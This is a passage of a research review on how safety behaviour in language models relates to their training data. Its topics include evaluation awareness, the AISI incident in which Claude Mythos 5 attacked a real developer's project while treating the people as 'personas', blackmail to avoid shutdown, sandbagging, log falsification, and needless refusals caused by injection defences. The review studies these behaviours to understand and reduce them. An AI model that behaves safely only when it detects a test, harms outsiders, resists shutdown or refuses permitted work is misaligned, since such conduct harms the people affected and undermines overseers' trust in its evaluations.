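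The names would be equally familiar, so a model that reacts only to names would abstain equally often whether or not it had learned the fact. Varying the number of mentions would show the effect of familiarity separately. Asking for both facts about each person matters because the type of fact can also make a difference, as *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) indicates. The researcher would also need to confirm that the model had learned the facts, and could do so by asking declined questions again and requiring an answer, as in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025).

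An experiment with the same invented people could test whether the abstention data cause the shortcut. One copy of the model would train on examples from only the first and last rows of the table, and another on the same number of examples spread over all four rows. If the second copy made fewer mistakes in the middle rows with new names, the combinations missing from the first copy's training data would be a cause of the shortcut. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a similar approach for questions that lack necessary information, rather than questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. It takes many of its unanswerable examples from a set of altered versions of solvable mathematics problems, so the subject gives no clue to whether an answer exists.

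Research that traces abstention to individual training examples has so far studied other kinds of question. Luo and colleagues targeted questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. One fine-tuning example they found helpful was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the original answer declined to give. Rewriting the selected answers as abstentions raised the share of unanswerable questions that OLMo 2 7B declined from 46.9% to between 59.7% and 63.3%. Using random examples instead raised it to 50.2%. The gain was mostly on the two targeted kinds of question and much smaller on questions that lacked context, so abstention may be several habits rather than one general sense of ignorance.

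No one can answer these questions, so the results don't show which examples teach a model to abstain when an answer exists but the model doesn't know it. Tracing that behavior would also require pretraining data, to connect how familiar a name is to the model with the texts that mention it. Researchers could use Olmo 3's public pretraining text to count how often a name appears with and without the fact in question.

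## Safe answers that depend on the prompt looking like a test

A prompt's resemblance to a test can affect whether a model behaves safely. Many prompts in safety benchmarks have features that are rare in real requests. For example, they ask bluntly for something harmful without any context, or have a placeholder where a company's name should be. If a model learned to behave safely on such prompts, its safe behavior may depend on these features. Resembling a test is a superficial cue, because a harmful request is just as harmful when it comes from a real user. Benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting this dependence because nearly all their prompts resemble tests.

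Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers look for it in the model's writing, activations and behavior, and these signs often conflict.

### Stated, internal and behavioral signs

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Test awareness counts as stated if the chain of thought mentions that the prompt may be a test. Researchers usually have a judge model count these mentions.

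A model's awareness of being tested can also be present only in its activations. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from real use. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, so the model's activations already distinguish these tests from real use.

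Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared stated and internal awareness of being tested in six open models. They computed a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it is talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, this direction ranked a test question above a real conversation more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness. Prompts with the most test-like activations were hardly more likely to produce a mention of a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better.

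Much of a model's apparent ability to recognize tests can come from recognizing their format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could classify conversations as tests or real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, ranked a test above a real conversation 71.4% of the time, compared with 81.9% for people. On prompts where a benchmark-like format was no longer a reliable sign of a test, the best score fell to 62.2%, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 67.6% to 50.8%, which is close to guessing.

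The third sign is a change in behavior without mention of a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in tests than in real use. They resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often. It is harder to show that behavior changed without internal awareness of the test, because a probe that finds nothing may be measuring the wrong direction in the model's activations.

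### Training on documents about evaluations

Researchers deliberately trained the type-hint habit into the model. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) asked whether a similar effect could arise from ordinary pretraining. Pretraining text contains many papers and posts about how people test AI systems, and a model could learn from them what tests look like and which behavior scores well.

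The researchers generated about 106 million tokens of documents on seven traits of evaluations: answers that are easy to verify, conflicting goals, ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, inconsistent environments, placeholders and unusual access. The documents described how evaluations are built but did not contain the test questions. The researchers trained three models on these documents, using the same method as in pretraining. For comparison, they trained control versions of GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 32B on random web pages, and a control version of Nemotron 49B on documents from earlier work that linked tests with type hints.

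The table shows refusal rates in percent, except in the last column, which gives the rate of harmful actions in a set of AI agent scenarios. Triggers has hypothetical and real versions of its tasks, and the StrongREJECT requests came with a prompt designed to get around refusals.

| Model and added documents | AgentHarm | StrongREJECT | Triggers, hypothetical | Triggers, real | OR-Bench, harmless hard set | Harmful agent actions |
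|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, none | 9.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 68.0 | 4.5 | 39.7 |
| Nemotron, evaluations | 30.7 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 68.5 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron, type hints | 16.5 | 18.6 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 6.5 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3, none | 8.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 8.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3, evaluations | 22.7 | 33.9 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3, web pages | 5.1 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 7.0 | 41.7 |
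| GLM, none | 50.0 | 95.5 | 63.0 | 71.5 | 26.1 | 18.7 |
| GLM, evaluations | 43.4 | 85.8 | 63.0 | 76.5 | 23.0 | 8.3 |
| GLM, web pages | 44.9 | 95.2 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 43.5 | 8.0 |

Nemotron and Qwen3 became clearly safer by these measures. For Qwen3, the comparison with the original model understates the effect, because the control, training on random web pages, made it refuse less. Compared with that control, training on the evaluation documents raised refusals on the real Triggers tasks by 28 points. GLM, however, refused less often on AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, and its harmful agent actions fell no further than they did in the control. When it answered AgentHarm requests, its answers were less harmful than before, which was not true of the control.

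Like the earlier retraining experiments, this one supports a causal claim, because the versions of each model differed only in the documents the researchers added. A survey of existing models couldn't separate knowledge of evaluations from age, size or safety training, because newer models tend to differ in all of these at once. The controls also make it unlikely that the effect on Nemotron and Qwen3 came from extra training alone, regardless of its content.

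It is less certain what the models learned from the documents. Text about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas might teach a model how to behave in any setting, much as Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems did. Neither control covered those subjects. If the models had mainly learned to recognize tests, one might expect refusals to rise more on hypothetical tasks than on real ones. They did in Nemotron (8.5 points against 0.5), but they rose 15 points on both in Qwen3 and only on the real tasks in GLM. Even the real tasks belong to a benchmark, though, and may look like it. A better control would use documents that cover the same harms and dilemmas but never mention evaluation.

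Deckenbach and colleagues also discarded every answer that a judge model flagged as mentioning a test. Among the remaining answers, the Nemotron trained on evaluation documents still did better than the original on five of six benchmarks, and refusals rose by 8.9 points on average. Qwen3 did better on four, with an average rise of 9.1 points. The judge agreed with a human annotator 87% of the time, so it probably missed some mentions. Still, removing answers that mention a test does not seem to remove the effect.

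### Stated awareness through the training of Olmo 3

Researchers can count stated awareness in the training examples as well as in the model's output, which helps them trace behavior to data. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured it in open models on about 19 benchmarks. According to the summary in Bharadwaj and Kirk's *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026), newer models mentioned tests more often. Roughly 3% to 6% of answers mentioned them, and models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in these answers than in the rest.

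Those mentions have little direct effect on a safety score. If 6% of answers mention a test and this raises their refusal rate by 18 points, the overall refusal rate rises by only about 1 point. Unstated awareness of being tested could add more.

The same study found that stated awareness nearly doubled from Olmo 3 Think to Olmo 3.1 Think, both 32-billion-parameter models. They share a base model and all their training data, but the newer one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. To find out when the awareness arose, Bharadwaj and Kirk gave saved versions of the model 444 harmful prompts from five benchmarks and collected eight answers to each prompt.

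At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the chains of thought mentioned a test. The rate was much higher during SFT and fell sharply after DPO. It rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts.

The training answers explain part of this. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data, 21% of the SFT answers mention a test. DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model, wrote those answers, so Olmo 3 could have learned to mention tests by imitating them. In the DPO data, 8% of the chosen answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones mention a test. That difference should favor mentioning tests, yet the model did so less after DPO. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many chosen answers that don't mention one. This is plausible, because DPO can also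 shift a model toward the general style of whoever wrote the chosen answers, but nobody has tested it by retraining. The datasets they counted are also labeled for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the doubling occurred in the larger one.

The fall after DPO may depend on the prompts or the judge. Heidari and colleagues used an honesty test and told their judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. They found no fall in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose rate was 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% in the final version. The rate rises in the last stage in both studies.

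It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes behavior. Prompts that lead models to mention tests are often ones they would refuse anyway, so Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same Fortress prompt that did and did not mention a test. Those that did tended to refuse more, and this gap seemed to grow during reinforcement learning but varied a lot from one saved version to the next.

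### Awareness without safety data

Reinforcement learning can increase this kind of reasoning even when none of the tasks concern safety. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined a capabilities-only stage of training for the reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Over this stage, the share of answers that identified an alignment test as such rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share on capability tests stayed at zero. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because reasoning about oversight also grew on a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

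One reason may be that working out how a task is graded helps a model earn reward. The o3 result limits how much of a model's safety behavior can be explained by tracing it to safety data. If a model refuses because it has recognized a test, it may have learned to refuse from safety examples and to recognize tests from coding or mathematics tasks.

Reasoning about oversight doesn't always accompany safer behavior. OpenAI compared the model after capabilities training with the released o3 on two tests. In the test that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test that gives the model a reason to do badly on purpose, that reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the first test learned better reasons for acting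 well or only stopped writing about oversight.

### Replays of an attack on a real person

If a model behaves safely only when it recognizes a test, it might also misbehave when it wrongly concludes that nothing around it is real. An incident in July 2026 looked like a case of this. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

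In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistaken description caused the attack. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code went in, removed misleading words such as "personas", and added between 0 and 16 clarifications. Some of these stated that the connection was to the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorized scope, and that an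 attack would affect real people. The model then continued its task from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access produced the results of its commands. The researchers ran this test 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. But when the researchers asked it about the situation instead, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued an attack they called harmful when asked.

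If the belief that the maintainer was simulated had caused the attack, strong evidence against it should have made the attack less common. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the plan to attack shaped the belief instead, which they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favored the answer that suited the attack. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its responses, though many human developers also have such files.

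The attack rate was already at its maximum without any clarifications, so the replays could have missed a modest effect of the added facts. Mythos 5 did take the summary into account, though. When the researchers added a section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The clarifications had already given the reasons for such an order, so the model's restraint seems to have depended more on the order than on the facts that justified it.

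Newer Anthropic models did better, possibly because they recognized the test. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its chains of thought. The newer models raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

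### Whether tests make the ethical question plain

A model might behave better in tests because the ethical question is plainer there, which would be a more respectable reason than recognizing the test. A benchmark prompt often asks for something harmful in a single sentence, while in real use the harm may be one detail of a long task. The model's remarks about a test could then be a by-product. Its safe behavior would depend on the harm itself, which it would fail to notice in harder cases.

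Some results from the 37 open models fit this reading. Nayan and colleagues added different statements before the same harmful requests and measured how often 35 of the models complied. The average was 18.0% with no added statement, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models were cautious only because they recognized a test, the last statement should have made them comply more. Perhaps both statements draw attention to the consequences of an answer. In a separate experiment on one model, calling a task hypothetical raised signs of test awareness in the model's reasoning from 1.7% to 3.9% but lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%.

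Compliance also varies with the kind of test a model describes. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) divided Qwen3-32B's remarks about tests into those about its ability to follow instructions and those about its boundaries. The model complied with Fortress requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about following instructions than after remarks about boundaries. This makes sense if refusal depends on the model raising the ethical question, which only remarks about boundaries do. But the model refused more often when it made either kind of remark than when it made neither, so mentioning a test may have an effect of its own.

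Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about a test changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which this had at most small effects on open reasoning models. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing features for fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered stated awareness and increased misaligned behavior. But a feature for suspicious content might also help a model notice wrongdoing, so the increase could be due to lower test awareness or to a weaker ability to notice wrongdoing.

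The clearest evidence that models respond to signs of a test comes from adding such a sign to the prompt without making the ethical question clearer. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied answers that a model's own values had quietly biased. When the researchers began each prompt by stating that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior, without saying what was wrong with a biased answer, the bias fell greatly.

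The AISI replays made the ethical question plainer without suggesting a test, and Mythos 5's behavior didn't improve. This doesn't rule out the possibility that a clearer ethical question improves behavior, because the clarifications were scattered through a long technical summary, whereas the researchers' separate questions asked the model about the issue directly. Mythos 5 could give the right answer when that was all it had to do, but it still went ahead with the attack when it also had a task to finish.

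## Whether safe conduct carries over to agent tasks

Some models, including Claude Mythos 5, behave differently in conversation than they do as agents, when they use tools to send messages, change records or run code. Agent tasks are therefore a good test of how deeply a model has learned to avoid harm. A harmful act is just as harmful when a model does it with a tool, so a model that has learned to avoid harm should also avoid it in agent tasks.

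Chat data may not teach a model to act safely in agent tasks. If every safety example is a conversation, "avoid harm" and "avoid harm in conversations" fit the examples equally well, and agent tasks are an empty cell like those in the 1,000-prompt example. Still, bad conduct in an agent task doesn't prove that the model learned the narrower rule. The harm may be harder to notice in a long task, or the instruction to finish the task may outweigh the harm.

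### The same request in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests in matched versions, one for plain chat and one for a model with tools such as bank transfers or patient records. Simple programs checked each tool call for violations, such as requesting protected health data or skipping a required approval. The table gives percentages under ordinary prompting, and the last column is calculated from the study's other figures.

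| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal | Unsafe tool call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 14 |

The third column would be close to zero if the same judgment controlled both replies and tool calls, and the last two columns would match if replies and tool calls were unrelated. Llama and Gemma fall in between, since a chat refusal roughly halves the rate of unsafe calls. For Qwen3, a chat refusal is a weak predictor of what the model will do with tools. Command R's rates are low partly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

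The two versions also differ in wording, because the tool version names specific tools. Rewording alone might remove some refusals, even in chat. Gupta and colleagues wrote two wordings of each request, so comparing the two chat wordings would show how often this happens.

The researchers also measured activity along each model's refusal direction. This activity was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and lower activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the activity to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. It rarely led to a safer call. The tool setting seems to weaken the refusal signal, but this explains only part of the gap.

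A model can refuse in words and still make a forbidden tool call in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models with tools that gave access to sensitive data. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those cases it had also made a forbidden call. *Mind the GAP* scored only the text after the last tool call, so the model may have fetched private records and then declined to pass them on. That is better than sharing them, but the model had still accessed data it should have left alone. Naming the tools made no significant difference for five of the six models, which suggests that wording isn't the main cause of the gap between what models say and what they do.

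### Chat training after a model learns to cheat

These studies tested finished models, whereas *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, tracked the effect of chat-style safety training itself. The researchers started with models that had learned reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. This had led to broader misconduct, a case of emergent misalignment. They then trained the models with human feedback on chat-like prompts.

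*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that misconduct fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misconduct remained in agent tests. The 70% is a share of the earlier rate, so a model that had misbehaved in 20% of runs would still do so in 14%. It is also the highest figure across several tests, so the training helped more in others.

Inoculation prompting worked better. During training, developers add an instruction that permits the bad behavior, for instance by stating that reward hacking is allowed. Hacking can then count as following instructions, so learning to do it is less likely to make the model generally dishonest or harmful. This reduced the broader misconduct by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. Adding the permission to finished transcripts and then using SFT did not prevent the problem, especially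 in agent tests.

Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the split between settings in smaller experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string. The questions were unrelated to programming, so the code-like format alone caused the increase. A model can reduce its loss on such a mixture by learning to behave one way in chats and another way in prompts that look like code.

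The order of training seems to matter. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples, it gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of prompts in the code format. This was still about ten times the rate without the format, but in this case chat training did carry over to prompts that looked like code. These prompts were single questions, though, and an agent task differs from a chat in more than its format.

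Inoculation prompting can also leave a model with cues that trigger misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, harmless system prompts that asked it to be honest or truth-seeking could trigger misaligned answers. The same prompts did not do this to the original model or to one trained on secure code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers. Repeating the training instruction made it misaligned 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. This difference may be one reason the method worked better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts.

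### Blackmail tests and what Anthropic changed

In one of Anthropic's tests of its released models, a model works as an agent with access to company emails. It learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test.

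Anthropic attributes the model's behavior in the blackmail scenario mainly to pretraining. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the company's safety training consisted of chats without tools. The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and then behaved as pretraining text, including science fiction, had taught it to expect an AI to behave.

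The evidence for this is indirect. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that its safety training was tied to the Claude character. A scaled-down version of the safety training only slightly reduced misconduct in a smaller model, so safety training probably didn't create the problem. But this version focused on safety data, so the result is weaker evidence on whether other parts of the full training, such as reinforcement learning on coding tasks, contributed.

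Kutasov and colleagues compared several datasets for fixing the problem. Most of their results are averages over three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs before the additional training.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the tests, safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
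| Scenarios like the tests, safe actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

For the second row, the researchers added an instruction when generating the answers, such as to be open and respect rules, then removed it before training. These answers discussed ethics more. In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude helped them think it through. For example, one user asked whether a power grid's automated defenses should be able to act more often without human approval. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have.

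Separate experiments used documents instead of conversations. The researchers trained a base model on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the starting model and the test were different. None of the stories was written to resemble the blackmail scenario, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

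### What the comparison says about depth

The advice data are the best evidence that more than a response to a familiar scenario carried over. In training, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, whereas in the tests the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on it. Although the advice data look little like the tests, training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which covers many other kinds of misconduct.

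Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A model can thus get a perfect score by learning the scenario, without behaving well in other situations. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

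The advice results also complicate Anthropic's explanation that chat-only training was the main cause, because the advice data consisted entirely of chats and still fixed the problem. The content of the earlier safety data may have mattered more than its format. That data mostly taught Claude to refuse users' harmful requests, but in the blackmail test no user asks for anything harmful. Gupta and colleagues' matched requests come closer to isolating the effect of format, because the harmful purpose stays the same.

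It is less certain that reasons made the difference. The answers in the table's second row differ from those in the first in how much reasoning they contain, but also in the values they express and probably in length and style. The final rewrite of the advice accounts for nearly the whole improvement, from 19% to about 1%, but it too could change the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. A researcher could isolate the reasons by keeping every recommendation fixed and replacing the ethical reasoning with equally long practical reasoning. If misconduct then rose again, that would show that the ethical reasons mattered.

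The released models can't settle this either, because Anthropic changed their documents, chat data and reinforcement learning together. One of these changes added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat exercises about harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the exercise, and the user's request stayed the same. Misconduct in the agent tests fell somewhat faster with these additions, but the experiment doesn't show whether the tools or the prompts were responsible. All these scores could also be inflated if the models recognized that they were being tested. Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that test couldn't have been in its pretraining data, but the model might still have recognized that the situation was artificial.

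### Changing how pretraining text portrays AI

Tice and colleagues test the role of pretraining more directly, because their 6.9-billion-parameter models differed only in the text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of selected material. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI to one model's training data, and the same amount about badly behaved AI to another's. For another model, they used a word filter to find documents about AI, roughly 9% of the web text, and replaced them with other documents.

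The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action on questions with and without matching documents generated by the researchers.

| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Questions without related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports Anthropic's attribution, because it shows that ordinary text about AI can make a model more likely to choose bad actions. But the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so the effect may not come from stories about dangerous machines. The third row fits Anthropic's attribution less well, because adding examples of badly behaved AI had no effect on the second set of questions. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on those examples did better than the one trained on ordinary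 text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct a behavior more easily if the model's earlier training included many examples of it.

The gap between chat safety and other kinds of conduct appears here too. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose bad actions slightly more often after SFT and DPO than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data, which covered harmful requests from users rather than the behaviors the questions tested, such as deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

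A developer may not need to repeat pretraining to get most of the benefit. When the researchers added the good documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end, the model chose bad actions 15.2% of the time after SFT and DPO, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. The good documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They did not protect the models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning on bad examples.

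This experiment isolates the effect of the data better than Anthropic's comparison does, but it provides little evidence about how agents behave. The models were too weak for realistic agent tasks, so they only chose between two described actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found with Mythos 5 that a model may judge an action correctly and still take the wrong one. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, although the effect of the good documents is probably too large to be due to chance.

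### Refusals before any threat appears

Safety training aimed at agents can also make a model cautious about the wrong thing. Agents often read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, where an attacker can hide an instruction, such as an order to delete data. Some developers train models to ignore these attacks, called prompt injections. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested three of these defenses on 97 harmless agent tasks. StruQ uses markers to separate trusted instructions from outside text and fine-tunes the model to respect the markers. SecAlign uses DPO to make models prefer answers that ignore injected instructions, and Meta SecAlign is a related defense from Meta.

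| Model | Defense | First step refused | First step malformed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

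SecAlign's refusals at the first step can't be responses to an attack, because the agent has seen only its instructions, its list of tools and the user's harmless request. An injected instruction would arrive later, in the text that a tool returns. In one task, the user asked for a quarterly report in a folder. The undefended Llama listed the files and found the report, while the SecAlign version replied that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool to do so.

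The likely explanation is in the training data. In one SecAlign example, a file contains an order to delete all files, and in the preferred answer the model declines to follow it. If most examples that mention files or tools also contain an attack, a model can fit them about as well by learning to decline whenever there are files or tools as by learning to ignore instructions from outside text. The data would then lack tool tasks without an attack, in which the model uses the tool in the preferred answer. Li and Zhao didn't retrain a model with such examples added, so this remains a hypothesis.

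Their other results suggest that superficial cues play a role. The Llama version of SecAlign refused 1 of 30 harmless technical texts that contained words such as "override", but 14 of 31 when the text was also about security. This resembles over-refusal in chat. The paper also reports that the defended models caught fewer attacks than undefended ones. However, the researchers had chosen 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended one didn't, which exaggerates the difference.

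Most of StruQ's failures, by contrast, were malformed outputs, which suggests that training damaged the model's ability to write tool calls more than it made the model cautious. The Llama version usually recovered on a later attempt and completed 80.4% of the tasks. Meta SecAlign hardly affected performance, so training against injection doesn't have to make an agent refuse ordinary work.

### Apparent risk and actual permission

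The models in *The Autonomy Tax* are small and date from 2023 and 2024. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with an agent version of the contrast pair. It varied how risky a task looked separately from whether the agent had permission to do it. For example, deleting customer records might look alarming but be authorized, while sending a routine report might break a rule that the agent discovers only during the task. The table shows results for these two combinations, in which the task's appearance is misleading.

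| Model | Completed tasks that looked risky but were allowed | Stayed safe on tasks that looked routine but were forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 almost never took a forbidden action but completed over a quarter of the permitted tasks, so it is not simply refusing everything. Still, it left most of the permitted tasks undone. Results from the two Qwen3.8 models suggest that lack of skill isn't the main reason, since the uncensored version completed 90.2% of the same tasks. That version was also much less safe on the forbidden tasks, so the safety training it lacks seems to contribute to both useful caution and needless refusal.

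*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training can't solve this problem, because whether an action is harmful depends on what the user has authorized, and that information is missing from the text the model sees. It therefore recommends that software outside the model limit what an agent can do. This is good advice when the model can't know its permissions, but in *AgentBoundary* the relevant evidence appears during the task. *AgentBoundary* trains a small add-on that uses this evidence to revise an agent's reasoning before its next action. Across ten systems, completion of the permitted tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on the forbidden ones rose by 5.4 points. The add-on left the agents' own weights unchanged, so at least some of the needless refusals came from agents not using evidence they already had.
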